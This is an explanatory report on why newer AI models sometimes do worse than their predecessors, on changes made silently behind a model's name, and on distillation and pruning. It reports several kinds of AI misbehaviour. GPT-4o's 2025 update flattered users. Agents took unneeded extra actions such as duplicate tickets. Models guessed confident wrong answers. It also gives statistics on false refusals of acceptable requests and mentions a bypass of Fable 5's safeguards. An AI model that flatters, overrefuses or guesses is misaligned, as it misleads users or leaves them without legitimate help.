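In July 2026, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reported a fall of similar size on office work. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to companies that build or use AI. Its test has 711 simulated workflows from airlines, bank human resources, logistics, manufacturing, fast-food restaurants and travel. In each, an AI agent looks up records, reads the company's policy and updates a database through software tools. The agent passes only if the database ends up exactly as an expert specified, whatever it tells the customer. Toloka ran each task five times per model and weighted the six industries equally.

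| GPT-5.6 model and effort | GPT-5.5 at the same effort | GPT-5.6 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | −3.7 (−5.7 to −1.8) |
| Sol, xhigh | 66.2% | 62.2% | −4.0 (−5.9 to −2.1) |
| Terra, medium | 65.7% | 57.0% | −8.7 (−10.7 to −6.7) |
| Terra, xhigh | 66.2% | 59.5% | −6.7 (−8.8 to −4.7) |

Sol is the fair comparison because it replaced GPT-5.5 as the flagship. Terra was a cheaper tier, so a lower score is less surprising. Sol lost slightly more than the 3.0 points that the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had added on the same tasks at medium effort.

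By contrast, Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka collected. The exception was τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of customer support that also requires exact changes to records, on which GPT-5.5 scored 93.9 per cent and Sol 85.1. Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in Toloka's business, ran that test, so the result gives Toloka's finding some support.

A general leaderboard is too coarse to reveal a 4-point fall within one model family. Toloka compared its scores for 17 other models with an index of agent tests from Artificial Analysis. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but individual models were typically about 9 points away from the trend line.

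Newer models do not seem to do worse on Toloka's tasks in general. Eleven other upgrades within model families, from seven companies, all raised the score on the same 711 tasks.

To find out what had gone wrong, Toloka examined every task on which one model passed at least four of its five runs and the other passed at most one. Across the four comparisons, GPT-5.6 had 123 such losses and 30 such gains. Toloka had a Claude Sonnet model read every case twice, and the ranges below show how far the two readings differed:

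| What went wrong in the failing GPT-5.6 runs | Cases out of 123 |
|---|---|
| An extra action, such as a duplicate ticket | 39–43 |
| A wrong value in the right record | 30–31 |
| The right policy, wrongly applied | 23–28 |
| A missing step or an early stop | 16–17 |
| Ambiguous instructions that allowed another reading | 4 |
| Failure to find the information | 3–4 |

In one travel cancellation, company policy excluded a $35 service fee from the refund. The failing model calculated the correct refund of $662 in its reasoning, then issued $697. In an airline case, GPT-5.6 made the contact update the customer had asked for but failed the task because it then opened an unnecessary ticket.

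Toloka's logs of 21,330 runs show the same behaviour. About 19 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs contained an exact duplicate of an earlier tool call, compared with 24 to 30 per cent for the GPT-5.6 models. The share of runs that left extra records in the database rose from 7 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent. But the share with tool errors fell from 21 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent, almost entirely because the GPT-5.6 models made far fewer formatting mistakes in airline tasks.

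The losses were also concentrated on tasks that other models usually solve. Sol at medium effort lost 7.9 and 5.4 points on two groups of moderately easy tasks but scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on the hardest fifth, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the losses.

The reviewing model knew which model had produced each run and whether it had passed, which could have biased its explanations. Its two readings agreed on the exact mechanism 77 per cent of the time. Toloka's auditors also examined 121 selected losses and traced only one to a failure to retrieve information.

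Toloka acknowledges that its result might instead reflect a change in how OpenAI served its models, because it ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July. A model can change without getting a new name. Xu and Wu ran all their models within about two weeks, and Sol also did worse than GPT-5.5 in their tests. This makes a serving change less likely to be the full explanation, although the tasks were different.

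The result has two other weaknesses. Six industries are too few to predict what would happen in a seventh. Sol did improve in manufacturing, and a test that treats each industry as a single data point gives a p-value of 0.19 for Sol at medium effort, which is far from statistically significant. Toloka also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need private tests. However, it published its scripts and results, and it disclosed five tasks with possible grading faults. Removing those tasks changed no result by more than 0.2 points.

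### Mixed results on other tests

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tasks, although it led by 6 points on Artificial Analysis's main index. It rated about 45 Elo points lower on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which means it would win about 44 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped work too early. It also solved fewer problems on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (68 per cent against 72), and its presentations rated lower than Sol's.

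Upgrades from other companies can go wrong too. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a slow program, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran every task three times and scored each result from 0 to 1. Three of the four upgrades that they compared brought modest gains:

| Older model | Newer model | Older score | Newer score |
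|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2 Pro | MiMo v2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time without submitting anything. On one task it discarded a good solution because it wrongly concluded that the solution broke the rules. The decline may depend partly on the harness. When Xu and colleagues changed the harness on 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6's average score rose from 0.21 to 0.64, a much larger change than any of the four upgrades produced.

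Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested how well ten models find flaws in written engineering requirements. Three evaluators agreed on the flaws in 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge, and each model then reviewed the set 100 times. The models were graded by F1 score, which falls when a model misses real flaws or reports false ones. The median score rose from 0.05 for GPT-4o to 0.43 for GPT-5, but was lower for later models, at 0.31 for GPT-5.1, 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 also scored higher than its successors on a second set of 20 requirements.

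Shefa and colleagues conclude that progress was unsteady in both the Claude and GPT families, but the Claude results look steadier when Opus and Sonnet are separated. Opus rose from 0.05 (version 4.1) to 0.13 (4.5) and 0.40 (4.7), and Sonnet rose from 0.18 (4.5) to 0.29 (4.6). The apparent setback came from comparing Opus 4.5 with the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The GPT decline is harder to dismiss, but the test is small. The study also did not set the reasoning effort, and differences in default effort between versions might account for part of the decline.

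GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models for SemiAnalysis on 206 difficult tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They call GPT-6.2 Astra "bad at software engineering", although it scored highest overall, with 19.3 per cent against 16.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. This weakness is not necessarily a decline from GPT-6 Astra.

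Newer models may be worse at research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, a model choosing at random would score between about 41 and 59 per cent nine times out of ten, so the results show no progress but are weak evidence of a decline.

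### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A newer model can answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and still give more wrong answers, because it declines to answer less often. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 reports that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59 per cent correctly, up from 47 per cent for its predecessor, o1. Its hallucination rate, the rate at which it gave false answers, rose from 16 to 33 per cent. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research.

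If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 for every 100 questions. Whether this is progress depends on the grading. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. If a wrong answer loses a point, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31.

Most benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing. A model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by declining. If each wrong answer deducted a point, the same guess would lose an average of 0.6 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 per cent sure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong grading favours confident guessing over admitting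 uncertainty. Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores may therefore also encourage guessing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes a point off for each wrong answer, so a model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The test also measures a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. OpenAI has improved on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 92 per cent at max effort, while Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra's at 51 per cent, with accuracy 4 points higher.

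Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort in November. The increase from 51 per cent may not be real, because the test changed in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The company warns that differences between the two versions do not mean that a model has changed.

Anthropic's flagships have become more accurate and seem to guess less. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 an accuracy of 65 per cent, and Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67 per cent and a net score of 43. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24 per cent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, was about 73 per cent. The current leaderboard gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, which implies 12 per cent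 wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. The October revision lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain this gain.

Google's record is less clear. At high effort, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Argon, but Carbon also scores 4 per cent at medium effort. A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows a lot, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining nearly every question it does not know. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third on the current leaderboard with 8 per cent, and another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first in an earlier edition with 1 per cent.

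Şenol and colleagues found that newer models handled the limits of their knowledge better than older ones. They wrote 3,000 questions that models should be unable to answer or would find very hard. Some are about invented people and places, events after the model's training, or obscure facts, and others ask for a value blacked out of a document. Their score combines how often a model holds back, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs of older and newer models, by an average of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1.

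The component results are more mixed. The gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 5 came entirely from better-calibrated confidence. Sonnet 5 held back less often than Sonnet 4 and gave unqualified wrong answers to 16.0 per cent of questions, up from 12.6 per cent. The largest gain was from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini, again mainly through calibration, but GPT-5.4 mini still gave unqualified wrong answers to 63 per cent of questions.

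Four pairs are also too few to establish a trend. If newer models were no better, all four differences would still point the same way one time in eight. Four other planned pairs dropped out, including both Gemini pairs, and none of the remaining pairs compares successive GPT or Claude flagships. Şenol and colleagues accepted only answers produced without reasoning, which is not how most people use a current flagship. Agreement between their grading program and human coders was also only moderate.

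### Tested causes and conjectures

Outsiders can measure how a new model fails, but only its developer can retrain it with one part of its training changed. Published tests are therefore much better evidence of which behaviour lowered its score than of which training decision caused that behaviour.

Changed formatting habits are the best-supported explanation. Comparing the strict and loose scores isolates the effect of formatting, which accounts for almost all of Sol's loss on IFBench. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Sol's formatting got worse.

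The evidence suggests that Sol's losses did not come from shortening its reasoning to cut costs. Xu and Wu found that Sol used slightly more output tokens than GPT-5.5 on olympiad mathematics (3,766 against 3,705 per question) and about 48 per cent more on IFBench, but scored lower on both. In Toloka's test, raising Sol from medium to xhigh effort added more than 1,000 reasoning tokens per run but improved its score by only 0.2 points.

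Toloka suggests that GPT-5.6 became better at pursuing a goal through many steps but worse at knowing when to stop. Toloka's logs show the extra actions, but it is a conjecture that training for long agent tasks caused them. AutoLab's results give the conjecture some indirect support. The best agents there kept testing and revising their work, while GPT-5.4 scored poorly because it often stopped after a brief attempt. Training a model to persist would improve its results on tasks like AutoLab's but could make it worse at work where each unnecessary action does harm. GPT-6 Astra's results fit the same trade-off, since it took about half as many turns as Sol and did worse on professional tasks. No outsider has tested this by training one model with two levels of persistence.

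Added caution explains only some of the losses. It played almost no part in Xu and Wu's results, because no model refused more than 5 of the 15,000 IFBench requests, and none refused any of the other questions. Refusals matter more in other settings. The preprint *When Better Means Less* (2026) compares OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest with the two GPT-5 chat models that OpenAI offered as replacements. Across the three models, false refusals (refusals of acceptable requests) rose from 4.0 to 17.7 per cent, and the share of fully original creative answers fell from 34.3 to 5.1 per cent. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions did not differ significantly.

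The preprint attributes the effect to safety training that reacts to keywords instead of meaning, but it was written without access to that training. The size of the effect also depends on how refusal is defined. AI judges using a stricter rubric put the rise at 15.2 to 42.8 per cent. The preprint lists Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, among its affiliations.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lower the overall GDPx scores of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. They also find that GPT-6.2 Astra's filters are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but that the model itself refuses some tasks the older filters blocked, so users still get no answer on those tasks.

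Trade-offs in post-training could explain all of these behaviours, since the same parameters have to serve every goal a developer trains for. Kan and colleagues attribute GPT-6.2 Astra's unpleasant manner to very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor example answers, but they don't test this, and OpenAI does not publish enough about its training for anyone else to check. Developers may be able to limit the losses with methods such as MUSCLE, cited by Xu and Wu, which aims to reduce the number of questions that an old model gets right and its successor gets wrong. If developers can train for compatibility in this way, the losses depend partly on what they prioritise.

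Some of the change may be random. Zhao and colleagues trained small models that differed only in random seed, and the models ended up with different abilities. Two flagships trained separately from the same recipe might also disagree on some questions, and none of the comparisons of successive versions can separate such variation from the effects of a new recipe. Measuring this variation would require a second full training run of the same flagship.

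## Can a model get worse without a new name?

Yes. Customers request a model by name, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and the developer decides what runs behind that name. Developers have changed the parameters, instructions or software behind a name several times, and some of those changes made the answers worse. Customers can test a named upgrade before switching, but a change behind an old name can arrive without warning.

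### What can change behind a name

Customers who call a model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, can usually ask for a fixed version. This protects them against some changes but not others:

| Layer | What can change | Does a fixed version in the API prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer retrains the model and keeps the name | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer's app adds different standing instructions to each conversation | Yes, since API customers write their own |
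| Default effort | The model thinks for longer or shorter unless the user chooses | Yes, if the customer sets the effort |
| Routing | Requests go to another model or another group of servers | No |
| Safety classifiers | Small AI systems that screen requests block or divert more of them | No |
| Compression | The developer stores each parameter with fewer digits | Only if the developer treats the result as a new version |
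| Serving software | A fault affects how the servers run the model or pick its tokens | No |

Users often suspect that developers compress models to save money. Rounding the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35, but can make it less accurate. In 2023 many users believed that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't inspect the servers to verify these claims. No developer names compressed parameters as a cause in the accounts of real declines described below.

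GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, like GPT-6 Astra's, depended on the surrounding software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain from keeping the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary when space runs out.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence that a model got worse under the same name comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

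All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the same test on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the answer they tended to guess had changed. The March version's responses often listed the possible divisors and stated that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

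Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version, which covers more tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing questions, correct answers | 86.6% | 82.1% |
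| Opinion survey questions, share answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Questions that need several look-ups, exact answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Visual puzzles, exact answers | 24.6% | 27.2% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.)

The revised prime test still gives little evidence that the March version could recognise primes. It got 97.6 per cent of the primes and 70.4 per cent of the composites right. Numbers above 5 that end in an even digit or a 5 are never prime, and about 67 per cent of the composites in the tested range, 1,000 to 20,000, end that way. Someone who ruled out only those numbers and called the rest prime would score about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with any factor below 30, so this shortcut could not help in their test.

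GPT-4's behaviour did change, however. Chen's prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March this request raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent, and the average answer was 638 characters long. In June the request made no difference, and the average answer was four characters long. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. They also pointed out that the code test counted a program as a failure if GPT-4 added any explanatory text around it, and never checked whether the program was correct.

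Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model gets mostly from pretraining, from behaviour, which later training can change easily and often. They argue that Chen and colleagues found changed behaviour and no evidence of lost capability. That is right about the prime-number test, but the model may still have lost a modest amount of capability. Epoch AI also scores the June version lower, though within the margin of error. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction does little to help customers, because a product that relied on the old behaviour breaks either way.

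### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal, together with changes to the use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not been able to identify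 a single cause.

OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Results on its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal signals to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

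OpenAI compared the two versions itself and withdrew the new one, so this case is well established even though the company gave no figure for how much more flattering the model became. A higher average score would have hidden this decline. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, all under the same name.

### Faults and settings around unchanged models

Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 without any retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

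- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.
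- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty setting on some of the chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai characters or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.
- **Lost tokens.** To choose the next token, the software ranks the candidates by probability. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token came first, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for ranking tokens.

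The corrupted output affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, for 56.5 hours according to Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*.

Benchmarks are poor at catching faults like these. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8 per cent of requests go there, the average score falls by 0.16 points, which is too little for any ordinary test to detect. Even if 16 per cent go there, the score falls by only 3.2 points. But once a user's request reached the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so a few people would have had the full 20-point drop while most saw no change. Anthropic also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helped keep its test scores up.

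Claude Code got worse in spring 2026 mostly because of deliberate changes, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium, but users complained and most never changed the setting, so Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it tried to speed up old sessions by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things.

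On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. On one test, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent. This evidence is unusually clean because only one line differed. None of the three changes affected customers who called the same models through the API.

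After users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, a team at OpenAI spent a week testing possible causes and found no single large one, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Prompt changes over the previous two months had made no difference. But people had begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough to need compaction, which lowers accuracy when repeated. Part of the decline therefore probably came from how people were using Codex.

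### Claude Fable 5 and its safety classifiers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed some requests, mainly about cybersecurity and biology, to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

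Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and that users receive a notice when Opus 4.8 takes over. It also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for these false alarms. Many users thought the model itself had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm took only a day to show that the parameters were the same and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

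Scores from June, before the stricter classifier, show how much diversion can matter in the affected subjects. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond when the testing firm Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, and 55.56 per cent when the firm counted each refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied the right answer to more than a third of the questions. On the firm's overall index, which contains few such questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92.

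Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner estimate because they differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic published their results side by side. Paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic attributes to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. That gap is larger than the gain from many point releases.

Users can see a visible handover, but at launch Fable 5 also had a hidden limit that weakened its answers about building advanced AI systems. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found the policy in the model's 319-page safety document and protested, and that Anthropic promised within a day to make the limit visible. In the apology that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic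 explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, while it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and so block fewer harmless requests. But when the limit is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the limit weakened the answer.

### What would settle a complaint

Chance alone gives many users the impression that a model has got worse. Suppose someone gives a model 40 tasks a week and it succeeds on 70 per cent of them on average. About one time in five, it will have at least four fewer successes in the second week than in the first, even though nothing has changed. Among a million such users, about 200,000 would see a drop of that size, and those who noticed would be the most likely to post about it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention another common explanation, that people discover more of a model's limits the longer they use it.

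Impressions are still useful as a warning. Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Claude before the developers' tests did. Turning a complaint into evidence takes a comparison, and a customer has to prepare for it while the model is still working well:

1. Save a set of real prompts whose answers a program or a person can check, and record how the model does on them. Developers retire old snapshots, so it may be impossible to measure the starting point later.
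2. Call a fixed version by its full identifier, and set the effort and the system prompt explicitly.
3. Ask every question many times. With 40 prompts and 25 answers to each, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is at most about 2 points, so a 5-point fall would stand out.
4. Spread the runs over several days and use the same service as the product does. In August 2025 wrongly routed requests peaked at 16 per cent on Anthropic's own service, but at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's.
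5. Run the same prompts through the developer's app as well, and record which model answered each one.

If the score falls in the app but not in the API, the likely causes are the system prompt, the default effort or the way the app handles long conversations. If it falls in both, the cause is more likely to be routing, classifiers or a serving fault. An older fixed version tested on the same days is a useful control, because a fault in the servers or the customer's own software would probably lower its score too.

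Few complaints include this kind of evidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user had gone back to GPT-5.4 for work that needed long thinking and cited a Reddit discussion of the same experience. The person who replied to the original complaint asked for the session number of a new conversation that reproduced the problem. With that number, the Codex team could trace a bad answer to the chip that produced it.

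## How are small variants made, and do they have scaling laws of their own?

Developers sell small variants of their flagships under names such as mini, Flash or Haiku. A developer can make one by training a small network from scratch, training a small network to imitate a larger model (distillation), removing parts of a larger model (pruning) or storing each parameter with fewer bits. Many developers combine these methods. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to distillation and to low precision. They find that a stronger teacher improves the small model only up to a point, and that the number of facts a small model stores depends mostly on its own size.

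### What a teacher's probabilities add

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only from the token that actually came next. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the probabilities that another model, usually a larger one (the teacher), gives to every possible next token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method:

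1. The teacher reads a text and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, z.
2. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities: q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training.
3. The student reads the same text, and the training software adjusts its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at the same temperature.
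4. The student also learns from the actual next token, at a temperature of 1.

The combined loss is a weighted average of the two lessons:

loss = w × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − w) × H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's at temperature 1, and y is the actual next token. The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average of −ln q over all tokens, weighted by p. Hinton's team got the best results when w was large, which puts most of the weight on matching the teacher. Multiplying by T² offsets the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's effect on the parameters by about that factor.

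Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into a", the next word is "glass", and the teacher gives four candidates the scores 5, 4, 3 and −2:

| Next token | Actual text | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 100% | 66.5% | 49.9% |
| bowl | 0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| jug | 0% | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| piano | 0% | 0.06% | 1.5% |

Suppose two students both give "glass" a probability of 60 per cent. The first gives "bowl" 25 per cent, "jug" 14 and "piano" 1. The second gives "bowl" 1 per cent, "jug" 4 and "piano" 35. Their ordinary loss is the same, 0.51 nats, because it depends only on "glass". Measured against the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the first student's loss is 0.86 and the second's is 1.76. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore penalises the second student for overrating "piano" in a way that training on the actual text does not.

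Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it also learned from the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the smaller network's bias against the unfamiliar digit, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

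### Learning from written answers

Developers now often train a student on text the teacher wrote. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, a customer supplies prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes answers and reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash learns to imitate them. This method works even when the student and teacher split text into different tokens.

A student model trained only on a teacher's finished answers can do badly once it makes a mistake. If it makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from a line the teacher would not have written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it. In a common version, the grade for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student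 gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.1, the grade is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning.

An early test in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) used a teacher and a student of the same size. The teacher, trained on school maths problems, solved 20.5 per cent of the test problems, and the student initially solved 14.4 per cent. Students that learned from the teacher outperformed it, and those trained on their own outputs did best. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that training on answers the student wrote earlier often works as well as constantly generating new ones, or better, especially when the teacher and student are poorly matched.

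### Training from scratch, pruning and rounding

The simplest way to make a small model is to train it on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B and went much further with Llama 3 8B, which it trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Pruning starts from a large model that the developer has already trained. Muralidharan's team at Nvidia ran 1,024 text samples through the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, measured how strongly each part responded, and removed the parts that mattered least. They then retrained what was left, with the original model as its teacher. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, compare the result, Minitron 8B, with its parent and with an older Nvidia model of similar size:

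| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B, the parent | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
| Minitron 8B, pruned and distilled | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

Minitron needed a fortieth as many tokens as Nemotron-3 and scored much higher. Some of the gap may come from better data, because Nemotron-3 belongs to the previous generation. A more controlled test clearly shows the benefit of pruning. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, pruned models had losses of 2.05 to 2.16, compared with 3.95 for a model that started with random parameters. The saving across a whole family is smaller, at 1.8 times, because Nvidia still has to train the largest model from scratch.

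The choice of parts to remove also matters. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports that Nvidia halved Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, and that the model with narrower layers beat the one with fewer layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) retested the version with fewer layers after some additional training and found that it kept only 49 per cent of the original's score on school maths and 34 per cent on a coding test. The paper treats this result as only suggestive, because Nvidia's data and pruning method differed from those in its own controlled experiments.

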